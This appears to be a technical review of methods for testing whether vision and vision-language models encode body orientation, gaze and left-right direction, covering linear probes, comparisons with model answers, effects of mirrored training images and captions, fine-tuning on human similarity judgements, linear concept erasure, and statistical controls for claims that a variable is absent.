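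Measured targets give much better evidence than the rating studies do about whether a representation contains a variable, but weaker evidence that the variable matters to people. Shkolnikov's data don't show that anyone's judgement of a scene depends on head roll, whereas Qin and Isik showed that a few positions and directions predict facing ratings well.

The measured tasks are also easier because most of Shkolnikov's images show a single hand, head or face, so the probe doesn't have to work out whose angle to report. When Ryan and colleagues stopped specifying which head their trained decoder should consider, it still worked in pictures of one person, but with several people it often predicted the gaze target of the wrong person. The average error rose from 0.104 to 0.169. A probe for facing could have the same problem, because it has to match two directions to the right people.

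Qin and Isik's probes for positions and directions came closer to this problem, and their best models reached a correlation of only about 0.5. Given the head-pose results, part of this shortfall probably came from the method. To find out how much, researchers would need thousands of wide scenes with measured directions for both people, and a probe that can pick out each person's patches.

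## Comparing what a model's activations contain with what it answers

Researchers can test a vision-language model for a variable by probing its activations or by asking it questions. Doing both with the same pictures can show which part of the model causes a wrong answer.

Most of these models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into one vector per patch. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model takes as input. The language model processes them and the question as one sequence of tokens (picture patches and pieces of words). Its final vector for the last token determines the first word of the answer.

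The two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | Correct answers | Answers at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | The variable is available at the probed layer, and the model may be using it | The variable reached the probed layer, so the fault probably lies in a later part or in the answer format |
| Probe fails | The probe missed the variable, or the model answered from some other cue | The variable may be missing, or both tests may have missed it |

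Correct answers are strong evidence against a probe's null result. If a set of pictures differs only in which way a pedestrian is walking, and the model nearly always names the direction correctly, then the encoder must have passed the direction on, whatever the probe scored. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that the variable is missing, because the question may, for example, ask for an unfamiliar unit. This probably accounts for part of the gap between the probe's results and the model's text answers on Shkolnikov's finger angles.

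Probing at several points helps locate a failure. If a probe can read the direction from the encoder's output but not from the connector's, the connector has either lost the information or rearranged it. If a probe can read the direction from the vector that determines the answer, the model has failed to turn that vector into the right word.

### Pedestrians and bicycles in a driving simulator

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* compares probe results with the models' answers for six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Three are general-purpose (Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL), two are versions of a model trained for spatial reasoning (VST-SFT and VST-RL), and one is fine-tuned for driving (DriveFusionQA).

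The researchers used a driving simulator, CARLA, to make sets of pictures that were identical except for one thing. In Orientation-1, a pedestrian moves left or right as seen from the camera, and in Orientation-2, a bicycle does. Another set varies which of a truck's blinkers is on. The pedestrian, bicycle or truck is 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres away. For each direction and distance, the researchers trained the probes on 400 pictures and tested them on 50 from a simulated town that wasn't in the training pictures. Since every scene appears with both directions, a probe can't predict the direction from the setting, as it could predict "facing" from a dinner table.

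They pooled the patches either by averaging them all or by region pooling, which averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately and kept both averages. If the dividing line runs through a pedestrian, the front of the body is in one part and the back in the other, so a probe might tell the two directions apart even if no single patch's vector records direction.

With plain averaging, the probes read the pedestrian's direction poorly at every layer of all six models. With region pooling, they had some success at 5 metres in the middle layers of the vision encoder, particularly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but their accuracy fell in later parts of the model. The bicycle's direction was easier to read, and probes using region pooling separated left from right well at short range in the encoders of the same two models. At 20 metres or more, accuracy was close to chance even for the bicycle.

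The researchers conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck for orientation at short range. The encoder keeps enough of the spatial layout for the direction to be worked out from it, but the language model doesn't turn this into a clear signal in the last token.

The language model did manage this for the blinkers. At 5 metres, probes on the encoder's averaged output were right 57.7% of the time for Ovis2.5 and 52.8% for Qwen3-VL, where chance is 50%, but both models answered every question about the blinkers correctly. Region pooling raised the probes' accuracy in the encoder to about 92% and 86%, and in the middle of the language model a probe could read the answer even from averaged patches and the last token. If the researchers had probed only the averaged encoder output, they could easily have concluded that neither model could detect which blinker was on.

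The table compares answers about direction at 5 metres with probes on the last token's final vector, which determines the answer. Each figure is the percentage correct on 100 test pictures.

| Model | Pedestrian: probe | Pedestrian: answers | Bicycle: probe | Bicycle: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 64.9 | 50 | 84.0 | 49 |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.0 | 53 | 79.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.5 | 45 | 75.0 | 40 |
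| VST-SFT | 62.6 | 50 | 85.5 | 49 |
| VST-RL | 66.7 | 50 | 87.0 | 38 |
| DriveFusionQA | 66.6 | 50 | 79.4 | 50 |

The researchers call it a cognitive failure when a probe can read the variable from the last layer but the model still answers wrongly, as happened with the bicycle. They call it a perceptual failure when a linear probe can't read the variable there. The term "perceptual" is somewhat misleading, because the variable may have got through the encoder and become unreadable in the language model. The pedestrian results are close to a perceptual failure, since the probes were only slightly better than chance.

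### Why a readable answer can come out wrong

It may seem odd that a probe can read the right answer from a model's last layer when the model itself gets it wrong. The model's last step is also linear. Each word k has a weight vector u_k, and its score is u_k · h, where h is the last token's final vector. The model prefers "Left" to "Right" when

(u_Left − u_Right) · h > 0

A probe instead predicts "left" when w · h + b > 0, and the researchers fit w and b to this task. Suppose the model's difference in scores is 3 + d, where d is +1 for a pedestrian walking left and −1 for one walking right. The difference is positive in both cases, so the model always answers "Left" and is correct half the time. A probe can subtract the 3 and be correct every time.

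Six of the twelve scores for answers in the table are exactly 50%. In most of these cases, the model's answer probably didn't depend on the direction at all, so it got exactly one picture right in each matched pair. A model that guessed at random would get exactly 50 out of 100 right only about 8% of the time.

The driving study also tested whether other words were taking probability from the correct one, as when a model spreads its probability over several spellings of "none" although the expected answer is "No". The researchers fitted a regression to the scores of all roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, with a penalty that left only a few in use. In several tasks, this closed most of the gap between the model and the probe. For VST-SFT and the bicycle, it found no useful tokens, but this test was weak because it used only 24 pictures per direction, spread across all six distances.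 At most of those distances, the direction could hardly be read from any part of the model.

The wording of a question can affect a model's accuracy as much as anything in the picture. The researchers also asked the questions without listing the possible answers, then compared the probabilities the model gave to those answers. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 52% on the blinkers and from 100% to 50% on which side of the road a pedestrian was walking. A researcher who had used only this second method would have recorded the model as failing on two variables that it can report perfectly when the answers are listed.

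### A tilted line and the dot it points to

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for the angle of a line. The picture has a short line inside a circle at the lower left, tilted 23.5° from the horizontal, and a column of 11 dots down the right edge. The task is to pick the dot that the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot, but 131 people gave an average answer of 4.65, counting the top dot as 1. Five vision-language models also chose dots that were too low. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the only one the researchers probed, averaged 5.22.

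Watanabe and colleagues trained ridge probes on 68 similar pictures to find out whether the model had lost the angle. On the encoder's last layer, the probe recovered the line's angle with an R² of 0.985 and an average error of 2.23°. After the connector, the figures were almost the same, at 0.981 and 2.43°. The language model therefore received the angle in a form that could be computed as a weighted sum of the activations.

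A probe trained to predict the dot had an average error of 0.71 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom, about six and eight times the probe's error.

This ratio needs careful interpretation because Qwen's errors could reflect either an illusion like the human one or a preference for the middle dot. The correct dot is at the end of the column, so a model that ignored the line and always named the middle dot would be off by 5 dots on both questions, and Qwen's errors are about that size. Watanabe and colleagues say that future pictures should have the correct dot in the middle of the column.

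The probe also had an easier task than the model. The 68 pictures showed 17 angles in four versions each, and the researchers tested the probe on each picture after training it on the other 67. Its training data therefore always included three pictures of the same angle, labelled with the correct dot. The model had to work out for itself where the line would go. Activations can encode a line's angle without encoding which dot the line would hit, just as they can encode a body's direction without encoding a judgement about facing.

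The researchers then applied the model's output layer to its intermediate layers to see which digit would be most likely if the model answered at each point. After the words "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, was the most likely digit in roughly layers 35 to 45 of 64, with a probability of up to about 0.5. By the last layer, its probability had fallen to 0.04, and 5 was the most likely digit at 0.29. The researchers interpret this as later layers overwriting a correct answer.

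That is possible, but 1 also led in the same layers after "The topmost dot is the", where it is correct regardless of the line's angle. 1 may therefore lead in the middle layers for some reason unrelated to the line. Testing a picture in which the line points to the fourth dot would help decide between these explanations.

Naming the illusion in the prompt or instructing the model to ignore prior knowledge hardly changed its average answer. When the prompt revealed the correct answer, the average fell from 5.45 to 1.35, so the model could at least give the right answer in the required format.

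### Answers that follow the head instead of the eyes

Some studies test only the models' answers. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two to four objects. In some he turned his head towards the object he was looking at. In others he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to look at the others.

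The revised version of the study tests GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-30B, GLM-4.6V and InternLM-XComposer2. The researchers gave each model every photograph with 16 different prompts, for 21,760 trials in all, and the model chose from a list of the objects. When the man could turn his head freely, GPT-5.2 was right 64% of the time with two objects, 46% with three and 31% with four. Guessing would give 50%, 33% and 25%. The 59 people tested on a separate set of photographs of about the same difficulty scored 94%, 88% and 76%.

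All five models relied heavily on head direction. They were more accurate when the head and eyes pointed at the same object, and they repeated their answer more often than chance when only the eyes had moved. When the two cues differed and there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the object the head was pointing at more often than the one the man was looking at. Prompts that told the models to focus on the eyes made almost no difference.

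Ryan and colleagues' trained decoder, Gaze-LLE, had the same bias. When the head and eyes pointed in different directions, one version found the right object in about 16% of the test photographs, which is below chance. In ordinary photographs, people usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so a decoder can score well on them mostly by using head direction.

Zhang and colleagues didn't probe any of the models' activations, and the answers alone can't show where the eye direction is lost, because two failures would produce the same wrong answers. The encoder may have discarded the eye direction because the eyes cover so few pixels. Or the encoder may have kept it, but the language model doesn't use it because the head's direction was usually enough in the training data.

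The choices of GPT-4o, GLM-4.6V and InternLM moved further from the head's target when the eyes pointed further from it. Only the eyes had changed, so these models must carry at least a coarse signal of eye direction. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL showed no such effect, so it is unclear whether they carry this signal. Probes could help to find out for Qwen3-VL, whose weights are public. The photographs with a fixed head would suit this well, because a probe that read only the head's direction would identify the eyes' direction no better than chance.

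### When a variable disappears in the late layers

One successful probe, with the obvious shortcuts ruled out, is enough to refute the claim that a model's representations lack a variable. A failed probe on a late layer is much weaker evidence that the variable is missing, because the model may already have moved the information to another token or begun to convert it into an answer.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, found a variable that faded in this way. Their study uses text-only problems about the observer's own heading, so it doesn't test whether a model can see which way another person is turned. In a typical problem, you see a plate, turn left by 90° and see a faucet, turn right by 180° and see a wardrobe, turn left by 360° and see the wardrobe again, then turn left by 90° and must say what you see now. The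 answer is the plate. Human volunteers correctly answered every problem they tried, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 48.7% of the 19,591 problems.

Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both. They were much less accurate on the observer's heading after the turn. In the vision-language models, the probes' accuracy on the heading rose through the early and middle layers, then fell. It peaked around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

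A linear probe can't form the products involved in combining several turns into one heading, and non-linear probes did score higher in preliminary tests. But their scores rose and fell across the layers in the same way, so the choice of a linear probe doesn't explain the decline in the later layers.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the late layers selecting an answer, after the early and middle layers have computed the heading. In support, they found that the parts of the model that most influenced the answer were in the late layers.

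The position of the probe suggests another explanation. The researchers probed the line break after each turn, but the model answers one step later, after the word "Observation:". In the late layers, the vector at the line break is mainly used to predict the next word, which is "Observation" whatever the heading. Information about the heading could therefore fade there but remain readable where the model answers.

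The same problem affects part of the driving study. Its probes on the language model used the picture tokens and the last token, but not the words of the question. The study cites work by Kaduri and colleagues suggesting that visual information passes through those words on its way to the last token. The language model's middle layers could therefore contain a pedestrian's direction at a word such as "pedestrian" without the probes finding it. This matters less in the last layer, because only the last token's vector there determines the first word of the answer.

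## Adding, training in and removing a variable

Researchers can also test a model by changing it, which probing and asking it questions do not do. They can add a variable to its representation, as Qin and Isik did with 3D pose, train the model on data that depend on the variable, or delete the variable and measure what the model can no longer do. Standard training may make body orientation hard to decode, because it often uses mirrored pictures and captions that seldom mention direction.

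### Mirrored pictures

Many vision models learn from randomly altered copies of each training picture, and a common alteration is a left-right flip. In many kinds of self-supervised training, which uses no labels, the loss is low when the model gives two altered copies similar representations. Training an image classifier encourages this less strongly, because the model only has to give both copies the same label.

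If this training succeeded completely, a picture and its mirror image would have identical representations. No probe could then tell a person facing left from the mirror image facing right, so the direction would be absent in the strict sense. But a probe could still tell whether two people face each other. In the earlier example, the facing score was (d_L − d_R)/2, where d is +1 for a person turned to the right and −1 for one turned to the left. A flip swaps the two people and reverses both directions, so the new d_L is −d_R and the new d_R is −d_L. The new score is

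(−d_R + d_L)/2 = (d_L − d_R)/2

which is the same as before. A model could therefore encode "facing each other" perfectly and not encode "facing left" at all. This could explain part of the low scores when Qin and Isik probed for their 12 pose features. A flip reverses each person's horizontal position and the horizontal part of their direction, which make up four of the 12 numbers.

*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) measured how far real training goes towards this extreme. When a network was trained with only crops and flips, the average cosine similarity between its representations of a picture and of the picture's mirror image was 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.63 when the same network was trained with only changes of colour and blur, and 0.56 when it had random weights.

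A similarity of 0.96 still leaves an angle of about 16° between the two representations, and a linear probe could use that difference if it were consistent from picture to picture. Ericsson and Gouk's probes recovered a good deal about the rotation of computer-generated objects, with an R² of 0.62 to 0.67 after training with crops and flips, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 after training with colour and blur. The gap was much larger for the positions of facial landmarks on one dataset (0.17 against 0.68). For the body poses of people playing sports, there was almost no gap (0.24 against 0.25), and the standard mixture, which includes flips, did best at 0.29. The experiment can't separate the effect of flips from that of crops, which also change where things are in the picture.

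Pooling may matter more than flips. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) gave AlexNet, an image classifier, nine views of each of many 3D objects, from one profile to the other. They computed an index that is high when a layer distinguishes a profile from a front view but not a left profile from a right one. For faces, chairs and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers, which keep a map of the picture, and above 0.6 in the next layer, which combines the whole map. Replacing that layer with a plain average gave a similar result.

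They explain this in two steps. After training, the last convolutional layer responds to a mirrored picture with a roughly mirrored map, so f(g(x)) ≈ g(f(x)), where g is the flip and f computes the map. An average h ignores where things are in the map, so

h(f(g(x))) ≈ h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

Unlike the average, the map distinguishes left from right. Farzmahdi and colleagues argue that networks develop such maps by learning to recognise symmetrical objects. Training on flipped images might also contribute. A vision transformer they tested didn't show the effect.

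Shkolnikov's head-pose results look similar, although his models were transformers. A mirror reverses yaw and roll but not pitch, and pitch was by far the easiest to decode from averaged patches in all three models. DINOv2's training includes flips, according to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025). The attention probe still recovered yaw from DINOv2 very well, so the flips hadn't erased the head's direction from the patches.

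Comparing whole representations can make the loss look worse than it is. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) reports that flipping an image barely changes CLIP's representation of it. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested whether the mirrored view among four could be found by picking the one whose representation was least similar to the rest. Across nine CLIP encoders, this worked 21% to 26% of the time, where chance is 25%. But Shkolnikov's probe could read horizontal gaze direction, which a mirror reverses, from the average of CLIP's patch embeddings.

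Developers can also change the training. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) switched off flips when fine-tuning a model to predict an object's angle, because a flip would have made the label wrong. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) keeps the flips but adds a second task, which includes predicting whether one copy of an image is flipped relative to another. A model can't predict this if it has discarded the difference between left and right.

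### What captions leave out

CLIP learns from captions, so its training does little directly to make it encode a property that captions never mention. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that people writing captions leave out whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures, for phrases such as "left of", then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe a visible spatial relation, whereas the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%.

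Five CLIP-type models trained on LAION chose the right caption for a picture of two objects ("on", "under", "left of" or "right of") between 26% and 31% of the time, where chance is 25%. Larger models and more data didn't help. When Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 pictures, the number of captions with spatial descriptions rose from 8 to 21 if the instructions asked for the positions of objects.

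This is only indirect evidence about body orientation. The search covered relations between objects, not words like "facing", and choosing a caption tests CLIP's text encoder as well as its vision encoder. The amount of spatial language doesn't explain every difference between models. Molmo's training captions contained less spatial language than LLaVA-1.5's (2.2% against 4.7%), yet Molmo did better on the spatial questions, perhaps because its training data also gave objects' coordinates. CLIP also predicted ratings of facing better than most vision models did, so it must have learned something that helps, whether from captions about direction or about activities that involve facing.

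### Training on human judgements

If standard training leaves social information hard to read, some extra training might make it easier to read. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tried this with the 250 clips of two people described earlier. They collected 49,484 judgements from 245 participants, who saw three clips at a time and were asked to "focus on what the people are doing and choose the odd-one-out". They measured how similar two clips are by how often participants left them together as the matching pair.

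They then fine-tuned five video and image models on the judgements about the 200 training clips, using LoRA, which Shkolnikov also used on finger angles. This changed less than 2% of each model's parameters. The distance between clips i and j is d(i, j) = 1 minus the cosine similarity of their representations. For a judgement that i and j belong together and k is the odd one out, the triplet loss is

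max{0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2}

If d(i, j) is 0.5 and d(i, k) is 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and it reaches zero once the odd clip is at least 0.2 further away than the matching one. This corrects the order within each trio but doesn't compare clips that never appear together. Garcia and Isik therefore added a second term six times in each pass through the data. This term takes 24 clips and rewards a high correlation between the model's distances and the human ones. The whole loss is 0.7 times the triplet term plus β times the correlation term, with β rising from 0.3 to 0.7 during training.

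The table shows how much of the variance in human similarity judgements each model explained on the 50 test clips, measured as a squared rank correlation. The noise ceiling was 0.213, and the best language model reached 0.134 using captions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
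| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |

Of the five models, only VideoMAE did not overtake the captions. A bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.173 for V-JEPA 2.1's gain. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the bootstrap treats 637 pairs of clips as independent although they come from only 50 clips. The triplet term contributed more than the correlation term, as V-JEPA 2.1 reached 0.158 with only the triplet term and 0.131 with only the correlation term.

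To check whether the models had only learned what captions contain, Garcia and Isik repeated the training with similarities between captions in place of human judgements. V-JEPA 2.1 then reached 0.123. They say this rules out caption transfer as the mechanism. That seems too strong, because training on captions produced about 60% of the gain, so most of the improvement may well come from content that captions also contain. The remaining 40% is more interesting for body orientation, since the verb "face" appears in only about 1.3% of the captions.

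### What the fine-tuned models encode

Garcia and Isik trained ridge probes on V-JEPA 2.1 to predict five social ratings, before and after fine-tuning. Predictions improved substantially for arousal (how intense the action is), dominance and valence (how positive the scene is), improved slightly for intimacy, and became slightly worse for communication. However, their conference abstract, *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception* (2026), lists communication among the ratings that improved. The abstract names CLIP, VideoMAE and TimeSformer rather than V-JEPA 2.1, so the choice of model may explain the difference.

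They didn't test body orientation or the existing ratings of how much people face each other. Ratings of communication became harder to decode, which weakly suggests that facing didn't become much easier to decode, because the two ratings are related in these clips. Maps of the model's attention suggest the opposite, because attention spread from one person's torso to both people's faces and hands. But these maps only show which parts of the picture influence the representation, not which variables the model computes from them.

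The fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 also did better on videos of simple shapes that help, hinder or chase each other. A probe trained on 400 of these videos classified 81% of 100 new ones correctly, up from 55% before fine-tuning. These videos contain no bodies, so fine-tuning must have improved something other than the perception of bodies.

Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception was a "latent property" of the pretrained models, which fine-tuning made accessible. To see how this could happen, suppose a representation has 100 numbers that record the setting and one that records whether the people face each other, all with a variance of 1. The distances between clips then depend almost entirely on the setting. Multiplying the last number by 10 raises its variance to 100, equal to the combined variance of the others. The match with human judgements could rise steeply, although the representation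 contains the same information as before.

Fine-tuning may instead have taught the models something new. LoRA could adjust up to 1.7 million of V-JEPA 2.1's about 86 million parameters (2%), spread over every attention layer. That is enough to compute products of existing variables that no earlier layer had computed. Almost everything visible in a clip is present in the layers in the strict sense, so it is more useful to ask whether a stated kind of probe could already decode the variable somewhere in the original model.

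Several comparisons would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Probing every layer before and after.** If a probe could decode facing in a middle layer of the original model, and fine-tuning only improved the last layer, then fine-tuning exposed it. The probes should also try unpooled patches, since the original model may lose the variable only in the average.
- **Training only a linear map on top of the frozen model.** A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so this can't make anything linearly decodable that wasn't already, given enough data. If it achieved most of the gain, the content was probably there.
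- **The same training from random weights.** If an untrained network improved as much, the judgements must have supplied most of the content. If only the pretrained network improved, that would show that pretraining helps, but it might have supplied only body parts and edges, from which fine-tuning then built facing.

Garcia and Isik report no comparison with random weights and no layer-by-layer probes for facing. Their results are compatible with either explanation or a combination of both.

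A variable can also be decodable when the training task never needed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help. Yet a probe on one of these models identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Most of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

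Ravichander and colleagues also inserted the letter c at random into strings of letters, though it was irrelevant to the task. The models still encoded its presence, and larger representations encoded it more clearly. So when valence becomes easier to decode after training on similarity judgements, that doesn't show that people judged similarity by valence or that the fine-tuned model uses it.

### Deleting a variable

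The direct way to test whether a model uses a variable is to remove the variable and see whether the model's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property, then subtracted each representation's component along the probe's direction. A new probe could usually still predict the property using another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered representations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

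Removing directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which is so high because this version of the test didn't hide the words from it.

| Property | Probe for the property | Guessing the most common label | Words, after removing the property | Words, after removing random directions |
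|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT's predictions clearly depend on part of speech. The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but removing this information didn't lower accuracy, so the final prediction step doesn't seem to need it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, removing it lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, so whether BERT uses it depends somewhat on the task. Removing grammatical relations made accuracy collapse, but the method removed 738 directions to do this, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful.

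LEACE, a method from 2023, removes far fewer directions. For a single variable z, it removes one direction in one step. This amounts to finding the best linear prediction of z from the representation, regressing each number in the representation on that prediction, and keeping the residuals. None of the residuals correlates with z, so no weighted sum of them does either.

Neither method removes information that a non-linear layer could recover. Suppose a representation consists of three numbers, d, p and f, each +1 or −1. d records whether a person is turned right or left, p records whether a second person is on the right or left, and f = pd records whether the first person is turned towards the second. If all combinations of d and p are equally common, d is uncorrelated with both p and f, so linear erasure deletes d and leaves p and f unchanged. But pf = p²d = d, so the next layer can recompute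 d by multiplying p and f. If the model's output stays the same after d is erased, the model may therefore still be using d.

For the same reason, Elazar and colleagues go too far when they say that a model can't use information that a probe predicts only at chance. For a linear probe, this holds only if the model's remaining computation is a single linear step.

No published experiment seems to have erased body orientation from a vision model in this way. A useful experiment would reverse Qin and Isik's test by erasing the pose features from a model's representation and measuring how much worse it then predicts ratings of facing. If CLIP's predictions hardly changed, its probe had probably been relying on the activity or the setting. A large drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because erasing pose also erases information correlated with it.

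*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reversed the left-right information in vision-language models instead of deleting it. The vision encoder in these models receives a position code with each image patch, which gives the patch's row and column. Reversing the column codes while leaving every pixel unchanged changed 83% to 95% of the main models' answers about which object is on the left or right, but only 4% to 8% of their answers about above and below. Reversing the corresponding codes in the language model changed at most 2.5% of the left-right answers. The models therefore use the encoder's column codes to tell left from right.

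The same intervention could show how a model works out which way a pedestrian is walking. Reversing the codes swaps the positions of the front and back of the body but leaves the picture inside each patch unchanged. If the answer reversed, the model must have been relying on the order of the patches. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably using details within them, such as the shape of a face or a foot.

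## Controls that a claim of absence needs

The evidence for a claim that a vision model does not encode body orientation will consist mostly of failed probes. A probe can also fail because of the labels, the pooling, the choice of layer or a shortage of clips, so a researcher has to rule these out before concluding that the model does not encode orientation.

### Defining the variable and checking the data

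"Body orientation" can mean the direction of the torso or of the head, relative to the camera, the room or another person. A model may encode only some of these. For example, training on mirrored pictures can remove the difference between left and right but preserve whether two people face each other. The researcher should therefore name the body part and the frame of reference. The probe should be trained on the sine and cosine of the angle, because a linear probe only partly recovers the raw angle.

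The labels need checking too, because noise in them lowers the score of even a perfect probe. The researcher can estimate this noise by measuring the same bodies twice with independent methods. If the two sets of measurements are equally noisy and correlate at 0.5, about half of the variance in each is noise.

It also helps to know the best performance possible on these clips. Belinkov describes comparing results with a "skyline", such as human performance or a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the input. If people can't tell which way the bodies in a set of clips are turned, a vision model's failure on them is unsurprising.

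Orientation also has to be visible in enough of the clips. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* gives a formula for this in the case of two classes, such as "turned left" and "turned right". Suppose only a fraction α of the examples show the variable at all, and that in those examples the classes lie s standard deviations apart in the representation. The smallest fraction that a test on n held-out examples can reliably detect is about

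α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, z₁ + z₂ is 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49. With s = 1 and 47 clips, the threshold α* is about 0.74, so the direction would have to be visible in roughly three quarters of the clips. With 400 clips, it would have to be visible in a quarter of them. Hai and Li recommend reporting an audit that falls below the threshold as "underpowered" instead of calling the model unbiased.

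### Layers, probes and training size

A claim that a model lacks a variable covers all the model's layers, so the researcher has to probe every layer. When Shkolnikov predicted finger angles from DINOv2, R² was 0.114 at layer 4 and 0.523 at layer 20. The researcher should also probe individual patches as well as their averages, because averaging hid most of the information about head roll in the same network.

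Linear probes are sensible to try first because they need the least data and their successes are the easiest to interpret. If they fail, a small non-linear probe can show whether the variable is encoded non-linearly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check on linear probes of a language model's internal states. A network with a hidden layer of 256 units improved on them by at most about 0.75 percentage points, which suggests that the linear probes had missed little at the layers tested. The check would be much less informative on 177 clips, because a non-linear probe could easily fail for lack of data.

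Ferreira and colleagues recommend comparing models across a range of probe complexities and, where possible, comparing representations of the same size. A small representation may reach its best score with a simple probe, and so look better than a large one that needs a more complex probe.

The researcher should then repeat the fit on smaller training sets and plot the score against training set size. In the earlier example of a variable hidden among 4,732 equally strong numbers, the expected correlation is about 0.10 with 44 training clips, 0.14 with 88 and 0.19 with 177. A curve that is still rising at the largest size suggests that more clips would help. But a test set of 47 clips is too small to show a rise like the one in the example, because the margin of error on the correlation is about 0.29. Cross-validation helps because it tests every clip in turn.

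### Positive controls

Qin and Isik accidentally ran a positive control when they tested 4D Humans, which outputs body orientation, and their method failed the control. A deliberate control would fine-tune a copy of the tested model until it outputs body orientation, then put the copy through the whole procedure with the same pooling, layer selection and number of clips. If the probes also fail on the copy, their failure on the original is uninformative.

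Success on the copy is only modest evidence that the method works, because fine-tuning may have made orientation far easier to read than it would be in a model that picked it up incidentally. A planted signal avoids this problem because the researcher can make it as weak as they like. Let h be the real representation of a clip. The researcher draws a random number t for each clip, with a variance of 1, picks a random direction u of length 1, and replaces h with

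h + c·t·u

The probe must now predict t. At c = 0 it should score at chance. The researcher raises c in steps, repeating each step with new values of t and u, until the probe detects the signal in, say, 80% of the repeats. This value of c is the detection floor. Random numbers are better here than the real orientations, because the representation may already encode those to some degree.

With few clips, the floor can be high. On 47 test clips, a true correlation has to be about 0.40 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. If the representation has 4,732 uncorrelated numbers with a variance of 1 and there are 177 training clips, a ridge probe reaches 0.40 only when c² is about 2.4, which means the planted signal must have more than twice the variance of any original number. At c² = 1, the probe would detect the signal only about a quarter of the time. Real representations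 are less uniform, so the researcher has to measure the floor for each one, and could usefully express it relative to the strength of a variable that the model clearly encodes, such as the size of the scene.

Researchers in other areas have begun to report the smallest effects their tests can detect. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026), which tests whether outside data improve forecasts for AI-related queries, found almost no effect. However, its test also missed planted effects of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point and detected only one of 2 points, so the null result is little evidence against small effects. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) planted signals in artificial brain responses and set its threshold at the signal strength that had an 80% chance of detection. According to the paper, this threshold applies to the scale of the simulation and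 doesn't translate into signal strength in real brain data.

Planting the signal in real representations is safer than planting it in simulated ones. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) developed a probing test for whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one or two percentage points in probe accuracy. On real models, a correction in the test varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution it was meant to be compared with. When Braun allowed for this, the p-value of the one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

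Researchers should also decide what counts as passing a control before they look at the real result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for a method that estimates how steeply a loss grows along a direction in a real model. The method had to give an estimate above 3 for a planted direction with fourth-power growth and about 2 for an ordinary direction. It gave 4.00 and 2.00.

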